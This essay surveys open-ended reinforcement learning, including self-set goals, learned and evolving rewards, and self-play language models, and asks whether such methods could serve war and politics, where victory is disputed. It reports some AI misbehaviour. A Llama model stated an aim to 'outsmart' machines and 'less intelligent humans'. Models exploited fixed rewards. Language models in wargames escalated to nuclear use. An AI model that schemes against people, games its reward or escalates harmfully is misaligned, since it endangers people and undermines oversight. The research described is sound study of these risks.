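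The length of the episode also affects what counts as success. XLand adds up reward over two minutes, so an agent loses no reward if its arrangement collapses just after the episode ends. A program scored on whether a simulated ceasefire lasts one year could ignore a war in the second year. Lengthening the episode only postpones the problem, since politics has no final step.

Joining two outcomes with "or" suits a government that values them equally, but not one that cannot compare them. If the goal is "keep the border province, or end the war a year sooner", the reward is 1 for either outcome, and the program will pursue whichever it can secure more quickly or hold for longer. If the cabinet has never been able to compare the two, the program will still choose between them, based on which is easier to get.

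## Agents that set their own goals and rewards

In XLand, a separate program generated the goals and chose which ones the agents practised. An *autotelic* agent instead sets its own goals. In some experiments, the reward function also changes without a designer adjusting it. If agents could learn this way with no objective at all, the lack of a win condition in war and politics would not prevent people from training agents for them.

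### What counts as new

Researchers often call such training *open-ended learning*, but few define the term. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) define it for any process that produces items over time, such as goals, reward functions or policies. An observer considers the process open-ended if, after any time $t$, it will eventually produce another item the observer finds new. Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many different items.

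The observer can be a person or a program that measures novelty, and two observers may disagree. Suppose an agent sets itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. An observer who treats each number as a new goal would call this open-ended, but one who sees the same goal repeated would not. To exclude such trivial cases, Sigaud and colleagues suggest choosing a more demanding observer or requiring new kinds of goal. An agent that has practised moving at different speeds might start arranging objects. But differences between kinds of goal can also be trivial, so the observer still has to judge which ones matter.

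The definition does not require the agent to become good at anything, and no one can observe an agent forever to check whether the novelty runs out. Sigaud and colleagues therefore describe a practical test from 2018. The agent first spends a long time in an environment without goals or rewards from its designers. The experimenters then give it tasks drawn at random from that environment. The test measures how much useful skill the agent has acquired, with the experimenters deciding which skills count, but it does not show whether the agent's learning is open-ended.

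### Choosing the next goal

An autotelic agent picks a goal, often one near the limit of what it has already achieved, and attempts it with a goal-conditioned policy. It then checks whether it succeeded, updates the policy and records the result. It uses these records to work out which goals need more practice, then picks again. The agent chooses its own goals, but it still needs a success test for each attempt.

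The simplest signal for choosing is *novelty*, which favours whatever the agent has tried least. *Learning progress* favours goals at which its success rate, $p$, is changing:

$$LP(g) = |p_{\text{recent}}(g) - p_{\text{earlier}}(g)|.$$

The absolute value makes the agent return to goals it has started to forget. A newer method uses a language model to identify goals that people would find interesting. The table applies all three signals to an invented household robot.

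| Goal | Previous attempts | Success rate, earlier and recent | Learning progress | Interesting to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the static on a television | 0 for each new pattern | 0%, 0% | 0 | No |
| Put a cup 11 cm from the wall, having learned 10 cm | 20 | 60%, 90% | 0.3 | No |
| Open the cupboard | 50 | 20%, 40% | 0.2 | Yes |
| Pick up the cup | 1,000 | 99%, 99% | 0 | Not any more |

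If the robot chooses goals by novelty, it goes to the television, because every pattern of static is new. If it chooses them by learning progress, it practises a trivial variation with the cup. It chooses the cupboard only when it relies on the language model's judgement.

*Autotelic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes signals for competence, such as learning progress, from signals for knowledge. A knowledge signal might reward the agent whenever evidence changes its beliefs, but *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that many small changes can then earn more than one large change while revealing less. Suppose an agent is 50 per cent sure that a door is locked. Trying the handle settles the question and moves its belief by 50 points. If it instead listens to hints that each move its belief up or down by 10 points with equal probability, until it is 10 or 90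 per cent sure, its belief moves by a total of 160 points on average. An agent rewarded for movement therefore earns more from the hints. Measuring each change by the information gained, in bits, avoids this problem because the expected gains from successive hints add up to the expected gain from all of them together.

POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an early example of choosing tasks by novelty. It trains agents to control simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, with one agent for each course. The program creates new courses by making small random changes to existing ones, such as widening a gap. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard and keeps those that differ most from earlier courses. It also tests agents on each other's courses and replaces a course's agent when another does better. Some of the resulting agents crossed courses that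 agents trained directly on them could not.

The original program compared courses by a few settings, such as gap width. A 2020 version treated a course as new if the agents ranked in a different order on it, so two courses that looked different counted as alike if the same agents did well on both. Both versions used a fixed reward for walking forward without falling.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2023, chooses training tasks by combining learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting. One test used Crafter, the game on which Craftax is based, with many trivial variations added to the list of tasks. Agents that chose by learning progress alone spent much of their time on these variations, while OMNI's agents learned more of the interesting tasks. Because the language model was trained on human writing, it may overlook strategies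 that people have never found interesting. Silver and Sutton's complaint about human prejudgement applies to choosing goals as well as to scoring them.

### Rewards learned over many lifetimes

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) trained an *intrinsic* reward function, whose only purpose is to help the agent learn. A separate *extrinsic* reward defines the task. Each agent's *lifetime* starts with a new task and a random policy, and lasts for many episodes. The policy learns only from the intrinsic reward, which a neural network computes from everything that has happened in the lifetime so far.

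An outer loop trains this network. It estimates how a small change to the intrinsic reward would have altered what the agent learned, and adjusts the network's weights, $\eta$, to increase the extrinsic reward, $r$, over the whole lifetime:

$$\max_{\eta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,\mathcal{T}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\Big].$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the random starting policy, $\mathcal{T}$ is the task and $T$ is the number of steps in the lifetime. The program discards the policy at the end of each lifetime but keeps the reward network.

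In one grid world, an agent could visit three objects whose rewards stayed fixed within a lifetime but varied between lifetimes. Object A gave between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. An agent maximising reward in only the current episode would go to C, which gave 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for A. But A was better than C in 37.5 per cent of lifetimes, so it was worth trying once. The learned reward led new agents to try A and C, avoid B, and then keep returning to whichever of A and C was better.

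In another version, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. The learned reward turned negative shortly before each swap, which made the agent less committed to its current choice and quicker to adapt. This worked only because the swaps followed a regular pattern that the network had seen in earlier lifetimes.

Agents with the learned reward did better than agents with ordinary rewards or hand-designed curiosity bonuses, but only the learned reward contained information from earlier lifetimes. RL², which carries a trained policy from one lifetime to the next, is a fairer comparison. It did better than the learned reward under the original conditions but poorly when Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the movement commands. The learned reward still worked because it depended on where the agent went rather than which command it used. It also helped agents that could move diagonally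 and agents with a different learning algorithm.

The outer loop trained the reward network to increase the lifetime extrinsic return. The network learned to encourage curiosity because curiosity increased that return, so the method still depends on an extrinsic reward.

### Creatures that stop collecting coins

In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tried to avoid giving his agents a permanent definition of success. The agents are simulated creatures that eat plants, reproduce and live for at most about 200 seconds. They share one policy, which keeps learning from all their experience. Their reward is a weighted sum of seven components: food, offspring, pain and four things they can collect or exchange, including coins.

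Bailey's method, RULE (Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation), changes the weights from one generation to the next, except for the weight on pain, which is fixed. Each creature inherits its mother's weights, along with an expectation of how much reward it should collect from each component by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares the reward it has collected from each component with the expectation. If it has collected more than expected from a component, its offspring inherit a slightly higher weight and expectation for that component, and if less, slightly lower ones.

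Creatures with harmful habits leave fewer offspring, which keeps this from reinforcing those habits across the population. Suppose one mother collects more coins than expected and passes on a weight of 0.31 instead of 0.30, but has only one offspring because collecting took up her time. Another collects fewer than expected, passes on 0.29 and has three offspring. The average weight among the four offspring is 0.295, down from 0.30.

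Coins had no use, but at the start they earned as much reward as a unit of food. Populations survived when up to 30 coins appeared every ten seconds. At 50 or more, the populations always died out because the creatures spent too little time eating and reproducing. Bailey then raised the supply gradually from 10 to more than 100. The table shows how many populations survived.

| Condition | Slower increase | Faster increase |
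|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy and reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning, fixed reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and genetic evolution, fixed reward | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Learning and RULE | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Learning, RULE and genetic evolution | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With a fixed reward, learning only postponed the collapse. With RULE, the weight on coins fell from 0.3 to about 0.03, and the creatures still picked up nearby coins but no longer gave up food or mating for them. Adding genetic evolution of features such as body size removed this protection when the supply rose quickly. Bailey suspects that harmful genetic variation shrank the populations before their rewards could adapt.

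When coins instead provided energy and made reproduction more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1. Creatures that had never seen coins also learned to collect the beneficial kind and ignored the useless kind. When the coins' poison was mild and increased slowly, 9 of 12 populations survived, but none of 12 survived a stronger poison that increased faster. These tests changed both the poison's strength and how fast it increased, so they don't show which mattered more.

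RULE can adjust the weights but cannot add a new component, so Bailey still decided what the creatures could come to value. The fixed pain component also includes a penalty for dying early, but the populations with fixed rewards had the same penalty and still died out. Weights persisted when the creatures that had them left descendants.

### Language models that write their own exercises

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models without any questions written by people. The same model proposes tasks and solves them. It writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples. If the program sorts a list and the output is 1, 2, 3, any ordering of those numbers is a correct input, and the computer can check an answer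 by running the program on it.

A correct solution earns 1. If the model solves a proposed task in a share $\bar r$ of its attempts, the proposal earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1\\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and a task solved four times gets 0.5. Zhao and colleagues' formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the model can sometimes solve, although they say that tasks of moderate difficulty get the most. Kinetix's learnability score, by contrast, peaks at a success rate of one half.

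The table shows average scores, in per cent, on human-written tests before and after training.

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter coder averaged 50.4 across the two subjects, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. It improved at mathematics even though it practised only on programs. However, Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that even random rewards greatly improved the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, though not of Llama models. Part of the gain may therefore come from skills the starting models had already learned from human text.

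Zhao and colleagues used only programs that always give the same output for the same input, because these are easy to check. The check covers only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. The Llama model sometimes produced worrying reasoning, including a stated aim to "outsmart" machines and "less intelligent humans", and Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

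Training the proposer may matter less than it seems. In an Absolute Zero test with a 7-billion-parameter model, leaving the proposer untrained lowered the overall score only from 46.8 to 45.4. *Search Self-play* (2025), which trains agents to find information, reports that a fixed proposer was much worse, because the solver soon succeeded about 90 per cent of the time and began to overfit. The results may differ because the untrained proposer in Absolute Zero still used the latest version of the model as it improved.

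Successors extend the method to tasks that a computer can't check by running a program. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) describes several of them, and *G-Zero* (2026) tries to remove the external checker.

| System | Source of the tasks | What the training relies on to judge answers |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | Running the program |
| R-Zero | A second copy of the model | Agreement among the solver's answers |
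| Agent0 | A second agent, with tool use | Agreement among the solver's answers |
| SPICE | Documents | Reference answers from the documents |
| G-Zero | The model itself | An internal signal of how difficult a question is and how informative a hint is |

Agreement among a model's own answers is a weak check on whether they are correct. If a model answers a question ten times and gives the same wrong answer six times, the majority vote marks that answer correct, and training makes it more common. *SPADE* (2026) notes that R-Zero stopped improving after a few rounds. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) found that a proposer with access to true answers could make results worse when the solver's reward depended only on agreement, because the proposer's cleaner tasks taught the solver even faster to give the same wrong answers consistently. Filtering the tasks that enter training improved stability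 more than adjusting the reward did.

Novelty is also a problem here. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes a "diversity illusion", in which new questions differ in wording but require the same reasoning, or repeat questions from earlier rounds. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of tasks can stagnate early without this showing up in standard measures. Under the definition of Sigaud and colleagues, training on questions that differ only in wording would count as open-ended when judged by a program that compares wording, but not when judged by a mathematics teacher.

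### The criterion in the outer loop

On one view, these systems still have fixed objectives, which have moved to an outer loop. In Zheng and colleagues' work, designers choose the extrinsic reward. Absolute Zero relies on the Python interpreter, and OMNI uses a language model to judge what is interesting. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a reward system for creative writing and role-play change throughout training, because the model learns to exploit any fixed version, but they still used three judges to determine whether the writing had improved.

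RULE is the hardest case for this view. Nobody instructed the creatures to preserve their population, and some weights left more descendants than others. Calling survival their objective may only restate the fact that those weights lasted. But the process is still a problem for a designer, because it favours whatever lasts, whether or not anyone wants it. War aims that evolved in this way might keep a government in power without benefiting its citizens. The process also learns from failure by letting creatures die, and some populations died out even with RULE.

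The opposing view is that an agent can acquire broad competence first and use it for any aim later. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and Li, 2026) provides some evidence for this. One network writes programs and another learns to predict their output, both starting from random weights. Neither trains on natural data, yet the predictor gets steadily better at predicting several natural datasets as training compute increases. Its training objective was still fixed, but was not chosen for any of those datasets.

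Both views can be right. The later aim does not have to exist during training. This would help a government whose aims are unwritten or likely to change, but not a cabinet that cannot rank two settlements.

The skills these agents learn are also more useful for some aims than for others. *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions* trained rewards step by step to favour more complex behaviour, and a simulated cheetah learned front-flips, which would be of little use for carrying a load. An agent that chooses what to practise based on its learning progress will favour goals whose results it can check quickly. In a simulated war, it might become very good at capturing bridges but remain poor at keeping an ally's trust, which takes years to test.

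## Whether the methods reach contests with no agreed victory

A program that is very good at capturing bridges may still lose a war, and sometimes people can't agree on whether it has lost. Generals and politicians have always faced this problem, which suggests that machines lack only better technique. Researchers who expect a deeper limit usually cite missing objectives, scarce data and unpredictable events, often together. These obstacles need different remedies. For example, more experience might help a program forecast an election, but someone would still have to decide what a party should want from winning.

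### The case that only technique is missing

When the American Civil War began in 1861, Abraham Lincoln's stated aim was to restore the Union. By January 1863 he had added freeing the slaves in the Confederate states. He had no formula for weighing one aim against the other, yet historians generally count him among the ablest war leaders. If a human brain can handle changing aims without a fixed win condition, there is no obvious reason a machine could not.

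Lincoln's example shows that the task is possible, but not that reward can teach it. He had never led a country at war, so he cannot have learned the task by trial and error over many wars. He looked for ways to win and also helped decide what winning meant. He had the authority to do that because voters had elected him and could remove him in 1864. People could reasonably object to a program changing a country's war aims, even if it chose well.

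An agent also needs only a better policy than its rivals, not a perfect one. A party without a theory of good government can still win an election by getting more votes. This argument works when both sides measure success the same way. In the Tet Offensive of January 1968, North Vietnamese and Viet Cong forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities in South Vietnam. They lost tens of thousands of people and held almost none of the towns for long. But the attacks persuaded many Americans that the war had no end in sight, and two months later President Johnson stopped bombing most of North Vietnam and withdrew from that year's election. An American program rewarded for territory and enemy casualties would have scored the battle as a clear success.

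Some skills, such as predicting what others will do and persuading them to cooperate, would help under many objectives. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero used both to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray them. In 40 online games against people, it scored more than twice the human average. Diplomacy itself has a fixed scoring rule, however. Deception is useful under fewer objectives, because a government that wants its allies' trust in ten years loses some of it with every lie they discover. The argument that skills carry over to other objectives is therefore strongest for prediction.

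### What Silver and Sutton are trying to build

Silver and Sutton, who called for an era of experience, have each founded a company to pursue it. Silver left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of his investors, Huang and Lin, describe an agent that starts with no human data and learns from its own actions "in a world built to teach it".

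The company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and has since hired Junhyuk Oh, who worked on the learned intrinsic rewards described earlier, to run reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, writes that the person training the model sets the reward. That description of the technique leaves the choice of objective with a person, but it comes from a journalist, not from Silver.

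Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls having a goal "a central part of the mind" and says that all learning is continual. Both founders hold what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations always need updating. They consider training on synthetic data "a big mistake" and want a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning while using only 20 watts of power.

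Both men want agents to learn from experience, but they seem to disagree about where it should come from. Agents can fight millions of practice wars in a simulation, but someone has to write its rules, including what counts as doing well. Learning from real wars doesn't require anyone to design a world, but each war happens only once.

Neither programme, as described in these accounts, includes a method for choosing an objective when people disagree. Huang and Lin hope for results in physics, mathematics, materials and medicine. An agent that proposes a new material can test it in a laboratory, but success there would be little evidence that it could tell a good peace from a bad one.

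### Three different obstacles

Three pairs of writers have given influential reasons to doubt that AI will take over strategy. Goldfarb and Lindsay, in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), argue that military AI makes people more important because wars often lack good data and clear judgement. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), expect AI to be much more useful to engineers than to chief executives. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think games give a misleading picture of what AI can do elsewhere. Only Goldfarb and Lindsay base much of their argument on objectives.

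| | Objectives | Data | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | People have to decide what outcomes are worth, and they often disagree | Combat data is scarce, unreliable and open to sabotage | An enemy will change the problem |
| Barak and Edelman | Long-term goals exist, but nobody can grade a strategy until it has run its course | The real world cannot go back to an earlier position and try another move | Beyond some horizon, more intelligence hardly improves forecasts |
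| Narayanan and Kapoor | Much of the control over AI should lie outside the systems | AI now has to learn from use, which takes time | AI will not clearly beat people who have AI tools at forecasting |

Unpredictability and a missing objective can occur separately. Someone who buys a lottery ticket knows what winning means but cannot predict the draw. A government that could foresee every result of two proposed peace treaties might still be unable to say which was better.

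### Judgement as a separate input

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action, where judgement means specifying the payoffs. In their earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they compare prediction with bread and judgement with butter. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter. Similarly, easier prediction creates more occasions when somebody has to decide what matters.

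If $s$ is the evidence, $\theta$ the unknown situation and $x$ an action, the decision is

$$\max_x \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid s)\, u(x, \theta).$$

The probabilities, $P$, come from prediction and the payoffs, $u$, from judgement. Suppose a drone's software gives a 90 per cent probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher and a 10 per cent probability that it is a bus. Destroying a launcher is worth 1 point and hitting a bus loses $c$ points. Firing is worth $0.9 - 0.1c$ on average, so an officer should fire if $c$ is below 9. If the probability of a launcher rises to 99 per cent, the limit on $c$ rises to 99.

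Two officers who set $c$ at 5 and 50 disagree in the 90 per cent case but agree to fire in the 99 per cent case. A third, who sets $c$ at 500, refuses to fire in both. Better prediction can therefore make some disagreements about values irrelevant without settling them. This somewhat weakens the comparison with bread and butter, since prediction sometimes reduces the need for judgement.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best in logistics and administration, where data is plentiful and goals are clear. Automation is dangerous when goals are clear but data is poor, because a weapon may identify the wrong target with high confidence and attack it. When data is plentiful but judgements are difficult, as in intelligence work, they favour people and machines working together. Strategy and command usually combine poor data with difficult judgements, so they think people keep the advantage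 there.

They also point out that a commander who can state the payoffs in advance only has to do so once, and machines can then apply them everywhere. Where the right payoffs depend on local politics, junior soldiers have to make the judgements themselves, so they need to understand both the politics and the software.

Their essay says that AI is "of little help" with political preferences and moral values. This seems too strong if the preferences exist but have not been written down, since reward models and assistance games can partly recover them. The claim is much harder to dispute when an alliance has never agreed on its aims, because more data about the allies would only give a more exact picture of their disagreement.

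A different criticism, from an article published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, is that the line between machine prediction and human judgement is likely to blur. If a staff officer sees only the five threats that a program ranks highest, the program has already influenced the officer's judgement of what matters. Goldfarb and Lindsay's division may therefore be a better description of how commanders ought to work than of how they will.

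### How far ahead intelligence helps

Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that a system could make plans lasting years, but they doubt that it would have much advantage over people with AI assistants. They compare a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers to a company run entirely by AI. They expect long-term strategy to be like forecasting the weather months ahead. A sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple one for tomorrow's forecast, but for a day several months away both do little better than the seasonal average.

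Barak and Edelman argue that leaders would come from the very top of the distribution of cognitive ability if fast reasoning were the key to leadership. As further evidence that it is not, they cite Swedish army entrance tests of cognitive ability. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and mayors about 0.6. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 above it, although they earned three times as much as the doctors.

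This is weak evidence about machines, because the scores reflect who gets the job, which also depends on ambition, contacts and luck, rather than how much better someone with far greater ability would do it. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI will change the world but won't take it over*, one commenter objects that nothing in the human record shows what a mind beyond the human range could achieve. Another argues that the skill needed for the best possible forecast keeps rising with the horizon, while the benefit of extra skill peaks at intermediate horizons, where good predictions are possible but difficult. The second commenter concedes that the benefit is small for the distant future, though a program that won every intermediate contest might not need to predict any further ahead.

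Some long-term plans also work without detailed forecasts. A state that invests steadily in industry and science will probably be stronger in thirty years, whatever crises occur in between. People can follow such simple trends too, so a machine's advantage would have to come from carrying out the plan.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than people using AI at forecasting or persuasion. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that some of their predictions in these areas have already failed or soon will. As a warning, it cites the history of chess, which Barak and Edelman also mention. In the 1990s and 2000s, a person working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone, but after AlphaZero the person added little. The parallel is a good reason not to assume that human-machine teams will always be best at forecasting. It doesn't show how to choose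 an objective, because the rules of chess already define victory.

### Three hundred and eighty-five wars

Suppose a general wants to know how often a plan wins, to within 5 percentage points and with 95 per cent confidence. For independent trials and a win rate $p$, the number needed is about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{0.05^2}.$$

The required number of trials is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 385. AlphaZero played that many games of chess in about 0.3 seconds of training. The Correlates of War list has 95 wars in 192 years, and at that rate 385 wars would take almost 800 years. Even if all 95 had been trials of a single plan, the margin of error would be 10 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between two plans with win rates of 50 and 55 per cent, the general would need more than 1,500 trials of each.

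A particular war or constitutional crisis happens only once, so a plan for it gets a single trial. A plan with a 5 per cent chance of success could win that trial, and nobody could tell it from a good plan by the victory alone.

The battles in a war are not independent, because they share the same armies, leaders and weapons. If the results of 100 battles have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they provide about as much information about the win rate as five independent battles.

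Barak and Edelman describe a related difficulty with long plans. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, about 37 per cent of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about one in 23,000 survives 1,000. An agent rewarded only at the end of the longer plan would almost never succeed. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. It has since worked for language models in mathematics and programming, but in those fields success can be tested and attempts can be repeated.

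*Temporal-difference learning*, which Sutton developed in the 1980s, suggests a partial answer. An agent learns from changes in its own predictions without waiting for the final result. If a program estimates on Monday that a town has a 60 per cent chance of holding out, and on Friday that it has a 40 per cent chance, the drop is evidence about the week's decisions. A single campaign can provide thousands of these changes. The program still needs some final outcomes to correct its predictions, or it may only learn to make them consistent with one another.

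Human strategists face the same shortage. Of 1,000 generals who have an even chance in every battle, about 31 will win their first five, so some celebrated commanders may owe their reputations to luck. If others are skilled, they must have learned from history, exercises, smaller operations and an understanding of how people behave, and a program could use those sources too. Measuring a win rate by trials alone takes 385 trials, but a program could learn something about strategy from fewer.

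It also doesn't depend on whether the objective is clear. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says that AI "needs to learn by doing" and notes that self-driving cars took decades. Almost everyone agrees on what a good taxi ride is, so disputed aims did not cause most of that delay.

### Whether simulation can supply the trials

Suppose a cabinet compares two war plans using a simulator that could run 385 wars in an afternoon. Plan A keeps a border province in 70 per cent of runs and causes 20,000 deaths on average. Plan B keeps it in 40 per cent and causes 5,000. Plan A raises the chance of keeping the province by 30 percentage points but causes 15,000 more deaths, so it is better only for somebody who values the province at more than 50,000 lives.

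If the average deaths are exact, 385 runs of each plan place the break-even figure between about 41,000 and 64,000. With 10,000 runs of each, the range narrows to between about 48,000 and 52,000. The cabinet now has the useful and precise question of whether the province is worth more or less than the break-even figure, and its members may all give the same answer. If they disagree, more runs cannot settle what the province is worth. An engineer who sets that value at 60,000 in the reward function has made the decision for the cabinet by choosing Plan A.

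Running a simulator more times also doesn't correct its mistaken assumptions. If the simulator wrongly assumes that the enemy will surrender when its capital falls, a program can practise a million times and still learn to march on the capital. The intelligent adversary that Goldfarb and Lindsay describe makes this problem worse, because an enemy that learns how the program trained has a reason to behave differently.

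People can dispute the scoring of a simulation while it is running. In Millennium Challenge, an American military exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank 16 warships in a surprise attack. The controllers refloated the ships and then restricted what his forces could do. Van Riper thought this made the exercise worthless as a test. The organisers replied that thousands of troops still had to practise their parts. Because he and the organisers disagreed about what the exercise was for, somebody would have had to decide whether the sinkings counted before training a program on the results.

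### The closest experiments

In the strategy game Civilization V, a player can win by capturing every rival capital, launching a spaceship, spreading a dominant culture or winning a diplomatic vote. In *Vox Deorum*, John Chen and colleagues (2025) had two language models choose the overall strategy while the game's ordinary algorithms moved the units. Over 2,327 complete games, about six times the 385 in the general's calculation, the models were competitive with the game's built-in program and played differently from it and from each other. But the game's designers had decided what counted as victory, and each route was open from the start, so a player had to choose between known win conditions, as XLand's agents did when a goal contained the word "or".

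In the BASALT competitions, entrants built agents for four Minecraft tasks, such as making a waterfall and building a house that suits its village, with no reward function or written test of success. People watched videos of two players at a time and decided which had done better. Stephanie Milani and colleagues published a dataset of more than 3,000 of these comparisons in 2023. Human players remained well ahead of the agents. The judges decided what counted as success, but they all worked from the same short description of each task and, unlike rival parties to a settlement, had no stake in the result.

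Crisis simulations are closer to politics. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models each play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 turns. They ran each model ten times from each of three opening situations. Every model escalated at least sometimes, often in ways that were hard to predict.

The simulation had no winner. The researchers measured escalation on their own scale, which gave 4 points for posturing, 28 for a violent escalation and 60 for a nuclear escalation. Two violent escalations therefore score slightly less than one nuclear escalation. That weighting may be reasonable, but another team could have chosen a different one and ranked the models differently.

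Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported a newer experiment in 2026. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with territory deciding the winner. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model surrendered. In games without an announced final turn, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained and never beat either of the other models. When the final turn was announced, it escalated much further and won three-quarters of the time.

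The deadline result suggests that the rule for ending a contest can matter as much as the player's skill, but it comes from few games. Even 21 games would measure a single win rate only to within about 21 percentage points. Real leaders also seldom know on which day a crisis will end, and they may have goals other than holding the most territory on that day.

No published study appears to have changed the victory condition partway through a strategic contest and measured how well a trained agent adapted. Payne's deadlines differed between games but stayed fixed within each game. The language models in *Vox Deorum* and the crisis simulations had not trained on those contests, so the results show how general-purpose models behave in them, not what reinforcement learning could achieve.

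Civilization would suit a direct test. Experimenters could train an agent to win by any route, then remove conquest as a way to win halfway through some of the games. They could tell both the agent and human players about the change and compare how they do, or leave both to infer it from the score. With 385 games for each condition, they could estimate each win rate to within 5 percentage points.

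A test of disputed victory would need a different design. Panels of judges with opposing political views could rate the final position of each game. The experimenters would have to report each panel's results separately, because an agent might do well by one panel's standard and badly by another's.
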